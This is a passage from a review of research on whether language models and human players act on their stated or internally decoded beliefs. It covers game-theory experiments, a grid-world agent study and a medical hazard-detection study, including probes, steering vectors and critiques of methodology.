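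The games against tit-for-tat show that a model can play badly even when its actions closely follow its stated beliefs, and the experiment with added text shows that stating a belief doesn't guarantee that the action will follow it. The most plausible explanation is that writing out the calculation helps more than writing out the belief alone. This would also explain why the models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested, which were allowed to reason first, could usually best-respond to a belief they were given.

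Sobotka and colleagues consider a scratchpad a promising remedy. Among the closed models, the two that used one stated more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the bias towards particular letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote down beliefs about its opponent's strategy in its reasoning. But the researchers reported the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, which had no scratchpad. Running it for the reasoning models would show whether their more accurate beliefs also lead to more points.

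### Asking for a prediction first

A shorter alternative to open-ended reasoning is to ask the model only to predict the other player's move. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. In this game, both players earn nothing if they choose different options. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it earns 10 and the other earns 7.

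GPT-4 did badly with a partner who alternated between the two options. It kept choosing the option it preferred, so the players matched in only half of the rounds and GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round. It would have averaged 8.5 by following the alternation. The problem persisted with different labels, payoffs and stories around the game.

When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth of ten rounds onwards as a player, and from the third as an observer of the same game. It could therefore work out what its partner would do, but it hadn't been acting on that prediction.

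This looks like a very simple belief-action gap, because the best response to a predicted move is to match it. But GPT-4 may have formed the prediction only when asked, and nobody outside OpenAI could probe its hidden states to check. Or it may have been holding out for its preferred option, which can work against a partner who eventually gives in. This partner never would, but GPT-4 couldn't be certain of that from the game's history.

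GPT-4 coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a technique they call social chain-of-thought. The technique also improved its coordination with human players, who more often believed they were playing with another person. The result differs from that in the matrix games because GPT-4 has almost nothing left to calculate once it has written down its partner's next move, whereas a model in a matrix game that has stated a probability of 0.7 must still compare two average payoffs. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures may not carry over to current models, but this difference between the two tasks doesn't depend on the model.

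Akata and colleagues also found that information in the prompt can change a model's behaviour without raising its own payoff. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once, even though the opponent cooperated in every later round. It started to cooperate again when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. Against an opponent who will cooperate anyway, cooperating earns the model 8 points a round instead of the 10 it would get by defecting, but it raises the two players' total from 10 to 16. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to maximise the model's own payoff or the total.

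### Beliefs supplied by an outside program

A prompt can also contain beliefs that the model didn't form. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tested this in Werewolf, using a DeepSeek model for all nine players. Three players are secretly werewolves who kill someone each night, and each day everyone votes on whom to eliminate. A separate program used hand-written rules to estimate each player's role from claims, votes and deaths, then added the main suspects to the players' prompts.

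The villagers' side won 20.5% of 200 games without added beliefs and 39.0% of 200 games with them. Both sets used the same random seeds. The change turned a loss into a win for 58 seeds and a win into a loss for 21, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Yet the players' actions matched the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time. This figure is low partly because it combines the two sides. Werewolves already know who the werewolves are and have little reason to vote against one another. Actions matched 37% of the time when only the villagers' side received the program's estimates, and 9% when only the werewolves did. The villagers also had good reason not to always follow the program. In the games where only they received its estimates, its top suspect was a werewolf just 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random guess among the other eight players at the start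 of the game.

In the one-sided experiments, the villagers' side won 25.3% of games when only it received beliefs and 31.3% when only the werewolves did. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple explanation that beliefs help whoever receives them. But each condition had only 150 games, so the difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of about 5 and could easily be due to chance. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the werewolves did worse when they received beliefs than in games without beliefs. They already know who the werewolves are, so a list of suspects gives them no new information and may have distracted them.

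The researchers point out that the main comparison also has a weakness. For the games without beliefs, they removed the beliefs but kept the rest of a prompt designed around them, which may have handicapped the players. As controls, they propose a prompt written without beliefs in mind and one containing shuffled beliefs. If shuffled beliefs helped as much as real ones, the improvement would have to come from the extra text, not its content.

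Telling the players more forcefully to follow the program didn't help. In 80 games with each version, the share of actions that matched the program's top suspect rose only from 25% to 28%. The villagers' win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a change well within the margin of error. The program often rated several players as almost equally suspicious, so following its first choice more strictly would have been little better than choosing among them at random.

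Behaviour changed most clearly for the witch, a player on the villagers' side who can poison someone. Without beliefs, witches used the poison in 29 of the 200 games and killed 22 players on their own side. With beliefs, they used it in 11 games and killed 4 of their own side. They poisoned 7 werewolves in each set. The numbers are small, but the beliefs seem to have helped mainly by discouraging bad uses of the poison, which the match with the top suspect doesn't measure.

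## Do human players, and models in other tasks, show the same gap?

Human players also fall well short of perfect consistency between their stated beliefs and their moves. Since the 1990s, experimental economists have asked players what they expect an opponent to do, paid them for accurate answers, and checked whether their moves were best responses to those answers.

### How often people act on what they say

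Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had 28 students play the same game for 60 rounds in fixed pairs. Each student chose Green or Red, and the two players' payoffs always added up to 8 points. One player in each pair had these payoffs:

| | Opponent plays Green | Opponent plays Red |
|---|---|---|
| You play Green | 6 | 3 |
| You play Red | 3 | 5 |

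This player should choose Green if the opponent's probability of choosing Green is above 0.4. Neither action is dominant, so beliefs matter in every round. Each point was worth 5 cents.

Before every round, the players wrote down the probability *r* that their opponent would choose Red. Nyarko and Schotter paid for these answers with a quadratic scoring rule, which pays less the further the answer is from what happens. In dollars, the payments were

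$$\text{if Red: } 0.10 - 0.10\,(1-r)^2, \qquad\qquad \text{if Green: } 0.10 - 0.10\,r^2.$$

A player who believes the probability is *p* earns the most on average by reporting *p*. Reporting *r* instead costs an average of $0.10(*r* − *p*)², which is tiny when *r* is near *p*. A player who believes 0.7 and reports 0.5 loses 0.4 cents on average.

The players' moves fit their stated beliefs in 1,272 of 1,680 choices (76%), about halfway between random play (50%) and perfect consistency. In the matrix games, Llama 3.1 70B's payoffs were about a third of the way from random to optimal, even though about half of those games had a dominant action.

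Nyarko and Schotter also compared the moves with the share of past rounds in which the opponent had played each action. Only about 55% of moves were best responses to those shares. They counted 739 choices where the shares and the player's stated belief implied different moves, and the players followed their stated belief in 540 of them.

If a researcher treated the share of past moves as each player's belief, the players would seem to ignore their beliefs 45% of the time instead of 24%. Part of a measured gap can therefore come from attributing the wrong belief to a player. This matters for the matrix games, because a probe for the opponent's strategy learns to decode something close to that share.

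The stated beliefs weren't very accurate. They earned the players an average of $4.26 over the 60 rounds, while reporting how often the opponent had chosen each colour so far would have earned $4.43. Under the scoring rule, always answering 0.5 would have earned $4.50. The human opponents chose the two colours about equally often, so confident predictions were risky. The models' stated beliefs also sometimes barely beat a constant 0.5, but most of their opponents in the matrix games were far more predictable.

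Nyarko and Schotter suggest that people may have stuck with less accurate beliefs because they didn't think of averaging past moves, or because they trusted their hunches more. Players may instead have chosen a move for some other reason and then stated a belief that justified it. Their beliefs would then match their moves without having guided them. The same doubt applies to models that answer questions about their beliefs after writing out their reasoning.

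### Small mistakes and costly ones

People's moves depended on how much was at stake. Nyarko and Schotter fitted a logistic curve to the choices, where *D* is how many more points Red should earn than Green according to the player's stated belief:

$$P(\text{Red}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.075\,+\,0.567D)}}.$$

The curve gives Red a probability of 66% when it is expected to earn 1 more point and 77% when it is expected to earn 2 more. Many of the inconsistent moves therefore gave up little expected payoff. If players had always best-responded to their stated beliefs, they would have averaged 4.19 points a round against their opponents' actual moves. They averaged 4, because each pair shared 8 points a round. The mismatch cost the average player about 0.19 points a round, or 57 cents over the session.

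Other experiments gave quite different rates. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) reviews several, including one by Rey-Biel (2009) with three-action games that people played once. Moves fit stated beliefs 69.4% of the time when the two players' payoffs had a constant sum and 64.9% when they didn't. Manski and Neri (2013) found a rate of 89% in a hide-and-seek game, in which one player hides $10 in one of two boxes and the other looks for it.

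The lowest rate of best response to stated beliefs comes from *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008). Participants played 14 three-action games once each, learned the results only at the end, and were paid for the accuracy of their stated beliefs under a quadratic scoring rule. A 2004 version of the paper reported that they failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games.

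Random play would match a belief half the time with two actions but only a third of the time with three. The last column of the table adjusts for this.

| Experiment | Actions | Moves that fit the stated belief | Share of the distance from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| Rey-Biel, constant-sum games | 3 | 69% | 54% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 76% | 51% |
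| Rey-Biel, other games | 3 | 65% | 47% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | Just over 50% | A little over 25% |

Hide-and-seek is also the game where a belief is easiest to use, since a seeker only has to open the likelier box. The other games require comparing weighted payoffs, as the matrix games did for the models. The results are consistent with this arithmetic explaining the difference, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

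Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker offer another explanation, that people see a game differently when they state beliefs than when they play. They tested statistically whether moves and stated beliefs were both noisy responses to the same underlying belief, and rejected this in most games. The stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than the moves. People seemed to consider the opponent's incentives more carefully when predicting the opponent's move than when choosing their own.

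Similarly, GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternation in the Battle of the Sexes when asked, but didn't act on it. Asking GPT-4 for a prediction before it moved improved its play, whereas Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking people for their beliefs mostly had no significant effect on their later moves.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that paying players to state their beliefs about their opponent changed play in a game where one player could earn 19 points from one outcome and only 1 from another. Only that player's choices changed, and only in the early rounds. They also found that beliefs inferred from the opponent's past moves predicted play better than stated beliefs did, the opposite of Nyarko and Schotter's result.

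The human results can be compared with the model results in only one respect, how well stated beliefs match moves. Nobody has decoded a belief from these players' brains, so we can't tell whether they also had better estimates than they stated. The share of past moves can't substitute for a decoded belief, because the players saw the information needed to calculate it but may never have done so. The experiments do show that some mismatch between stated beliefs and moves is normal, even among players who are paid to avoid it. A mismatch in a model is therefore not, by itself, a sign of a defect peculiar to language models.

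### A model in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a task without an opponent. Their model, gpt-oss 20B, which was also one of the main models in the matrix games, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. At every step it saw the whole grid and whether it was carrying the key. A planning program calculated the best moves.

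The researchers trained probes to decode the model's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open, then tested them on situations the probes hadn't seen. (The position probe was a small neural network; the other two were linear.) They did this before the model had written any reasoning and again at the end of its reasoning:

| Decoded from the hidden states | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
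|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position, out of 39 cells | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The prompt contains all of this information, so the probes show that the model had read the grid, not that it had inferred anything hidden. The decline after reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost track of its position, because the researchers took the second set of hidden states from the end of a long text, where the model may have needed only its chosen move.

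To measure the gap, Okcu and colleagues needed to know how much the model valued each situation. In the matrix games, the prompt supplied the payoffs. Here, the researchers inferred values from the model's own moves, by finding the values that made those moves most probable. If *q* is the decoded belief about the current situation *s*, *g* is the inferred value, and *T*(*s*, *a*) is the situation that follows action *a*, the gap for the chosen action is

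$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

In a constructed example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so a model that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise.

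The loss of precision could explain part of the fall. When a belief spreads over many positions, the expected values of the four moves become more alike, so any move looks closer to the best one. A broader measure, which compares the chosen move with the best move for each possible position and then averages, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. In situations the probes weren't trained on, it barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.670. The inferred values are also weak evidence, because they predicted just 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, with four moves to choose from.

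The clearest failures can be identified without inferring any values. In three cases, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered a separate query by saying that the way was blocked. Three selected cases aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, but they rule out the explanation that the model couldn't read the grid.

### What changed the model's moves

Okcu and colleagues also followed the model's preferred move through its reasoning. It settled at a median of 49% of the way through, compared with 98% for the action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For some decisions, the researchers also had the model's answers to six questions about the walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times in those decisions, and an answer became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 of those cases. Most changes of move therefore didn't come from correcting these facts.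 They may have come from working out a route, which the questions didn't cover.

Changing the written reasoning had a large effect on which move the model preferred. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that called the second-favourite move correct almost always switched the preference, unless the model was already very sure. When the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95, the preference still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases.

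Changing the hidden states did much less:

- Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as a random vector of the same length.
- Replacing a small part of the hidden states with the corresponding part from another decision never produced the intended move.
- Replacing the complete hidden states of the last 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases.

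This contrast doesn't show that the model ignored its beliefs about the grid, because neither kind of change targeted them. The added sentence named a move, and the steering vector pushed the model towards one. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers changed only the last 12 tokens of reasoning texts with a median length of 1,480, so the model could still draw on everything before them. A closer match to the steering test in the games would add a false sentence about a wall and, separately, steer the model towards the same false belief.

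### Hazards in patient messages

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, reports a much larger gap. Qwen 2.5 7B was given 400 patient messages or case descriptions and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. A linear probe on the model's hidden states had an AUC of 98.2%, while the model's answers identified 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. The study subtracts the second percentage from the first and describes the difference as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

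The subtraction isn't meaningful because the two percentages measure different things. AUC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless cases, without any cutoff. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards caught at one cutoff. A model could reach 100% sensitivity by calling every case a hazard, even if it couldn't tell hazards from harmless cases. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified about 96% of cases correctly and the model's answers 70%, a gap of 26 points.

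Much of that gap may come from how the researchers scored the answers. A program searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor" and counted any answer without one as a miss. But in the prompt, a care coordinator had shared the message, so the model often recommended contacting the patient's provider instead. A refined program raised the sensitivity to 72.9% and reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39. Some hazards concerned privacy, and a sensible answer to those might contain no urgent medical advice.

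The probe's figure is also confounded by authorship. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A classifier that recognised only whether the physician had written a case would have an AUC of about 83%. The probe did better, but it already reached 96% at the earliest layer, where averaging the hidden states comes close to averaging the words, so word choice alone could account for most of its success. In the matrix games, by contrast, probes couldn't extract the opponent's type until the later-middle layers. Testing the probe only on the physician's cases would remove the difference in authorship.

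### Attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the decoded information. They tested Qwen and Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of named medical concepts that researchers can adjust. The table shows results at the strongest settings, with random controls where the researchers ran them.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
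|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a correction vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a correction vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

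Changing the named concepts worked no better than random interference. Editing the sparse autoencoder's features had no effect, although 3,695 of them were associated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. An effect of exactly zero, even for random features, could also mean that the edit was too weak or didn't work as intended. Testing the method on a behaviour known to be steerable would have helped to check this.

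The correction vectors did best. Each was the average hidden state for hazards the model caught minus the average for hazards it missed, so it represented the model's response to a hazard more than the presence of one. At strength 1, neither vector produced a net gain. At strength 10, the layer-23 vector corrected 24% of the missed hazards and lost 6% of the correct detections, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at that strength.

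Even this result may overstate the improvement. About half of the supposed misses disappeared under the refined scoring program, so a vector could appear to correct some answers just by changing their wording. The researchers also don't report how many harmless cases became false alarms. Steering a model to recommend urgent care for everyone would correct every miss and lose no detections, but it would make the model useless for triage.

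### What an opponent adds

In all three kinds of model study, a readout trained on correct answers did better than the model's own behaviour, and some of that advantage may come from that training. For example, in a separate grid-world experiment with four rooms, a value model trained on the same hidden states predicted the planner's best moves with 96.0% accuracy but the language model's own moves with 45.4%. The language model's moves would be harder to predict even if it were using the same information, because they contain random variation, while the best moves follow a strict rule.

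Editing the text also changed behaviour more than editing hidden states did, in both the matrix games and the grid world. People's and models' moves matched their beliefs best when the step from belief to move was simple, as in hide-and-seek or a vote against a suspect in Mafia.

The games, much more than the other tasks, require the player to infer something hidden. The grid and the patient's message are fully visible in the prompt, so a probe can succeed by reading them. An opponent's type or card isn't in the prompt, and the player must work it out from moves that are partly random. Decoding it is therefore more impressive when simpler explanations fail, but there is also more room for disagreement about which belief the player was using.

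Opponents also react, so it can make sense to act against one's current belief. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) in which pairs of people played the same three-action game 20 times. The pairs that reached the equilibrium each contained a "teacher", who kept choosing the equilibrium action although it wasn't a best response to what the teacher expected the other player to do next. The teacher had a belief-action gap in individual rounds because they were giving up points early to change the other player's behaviour over the whole game. This couldn't work on a wall in a grid or on the fixed opponents in the matrix games, because neither responds to a player's moves.
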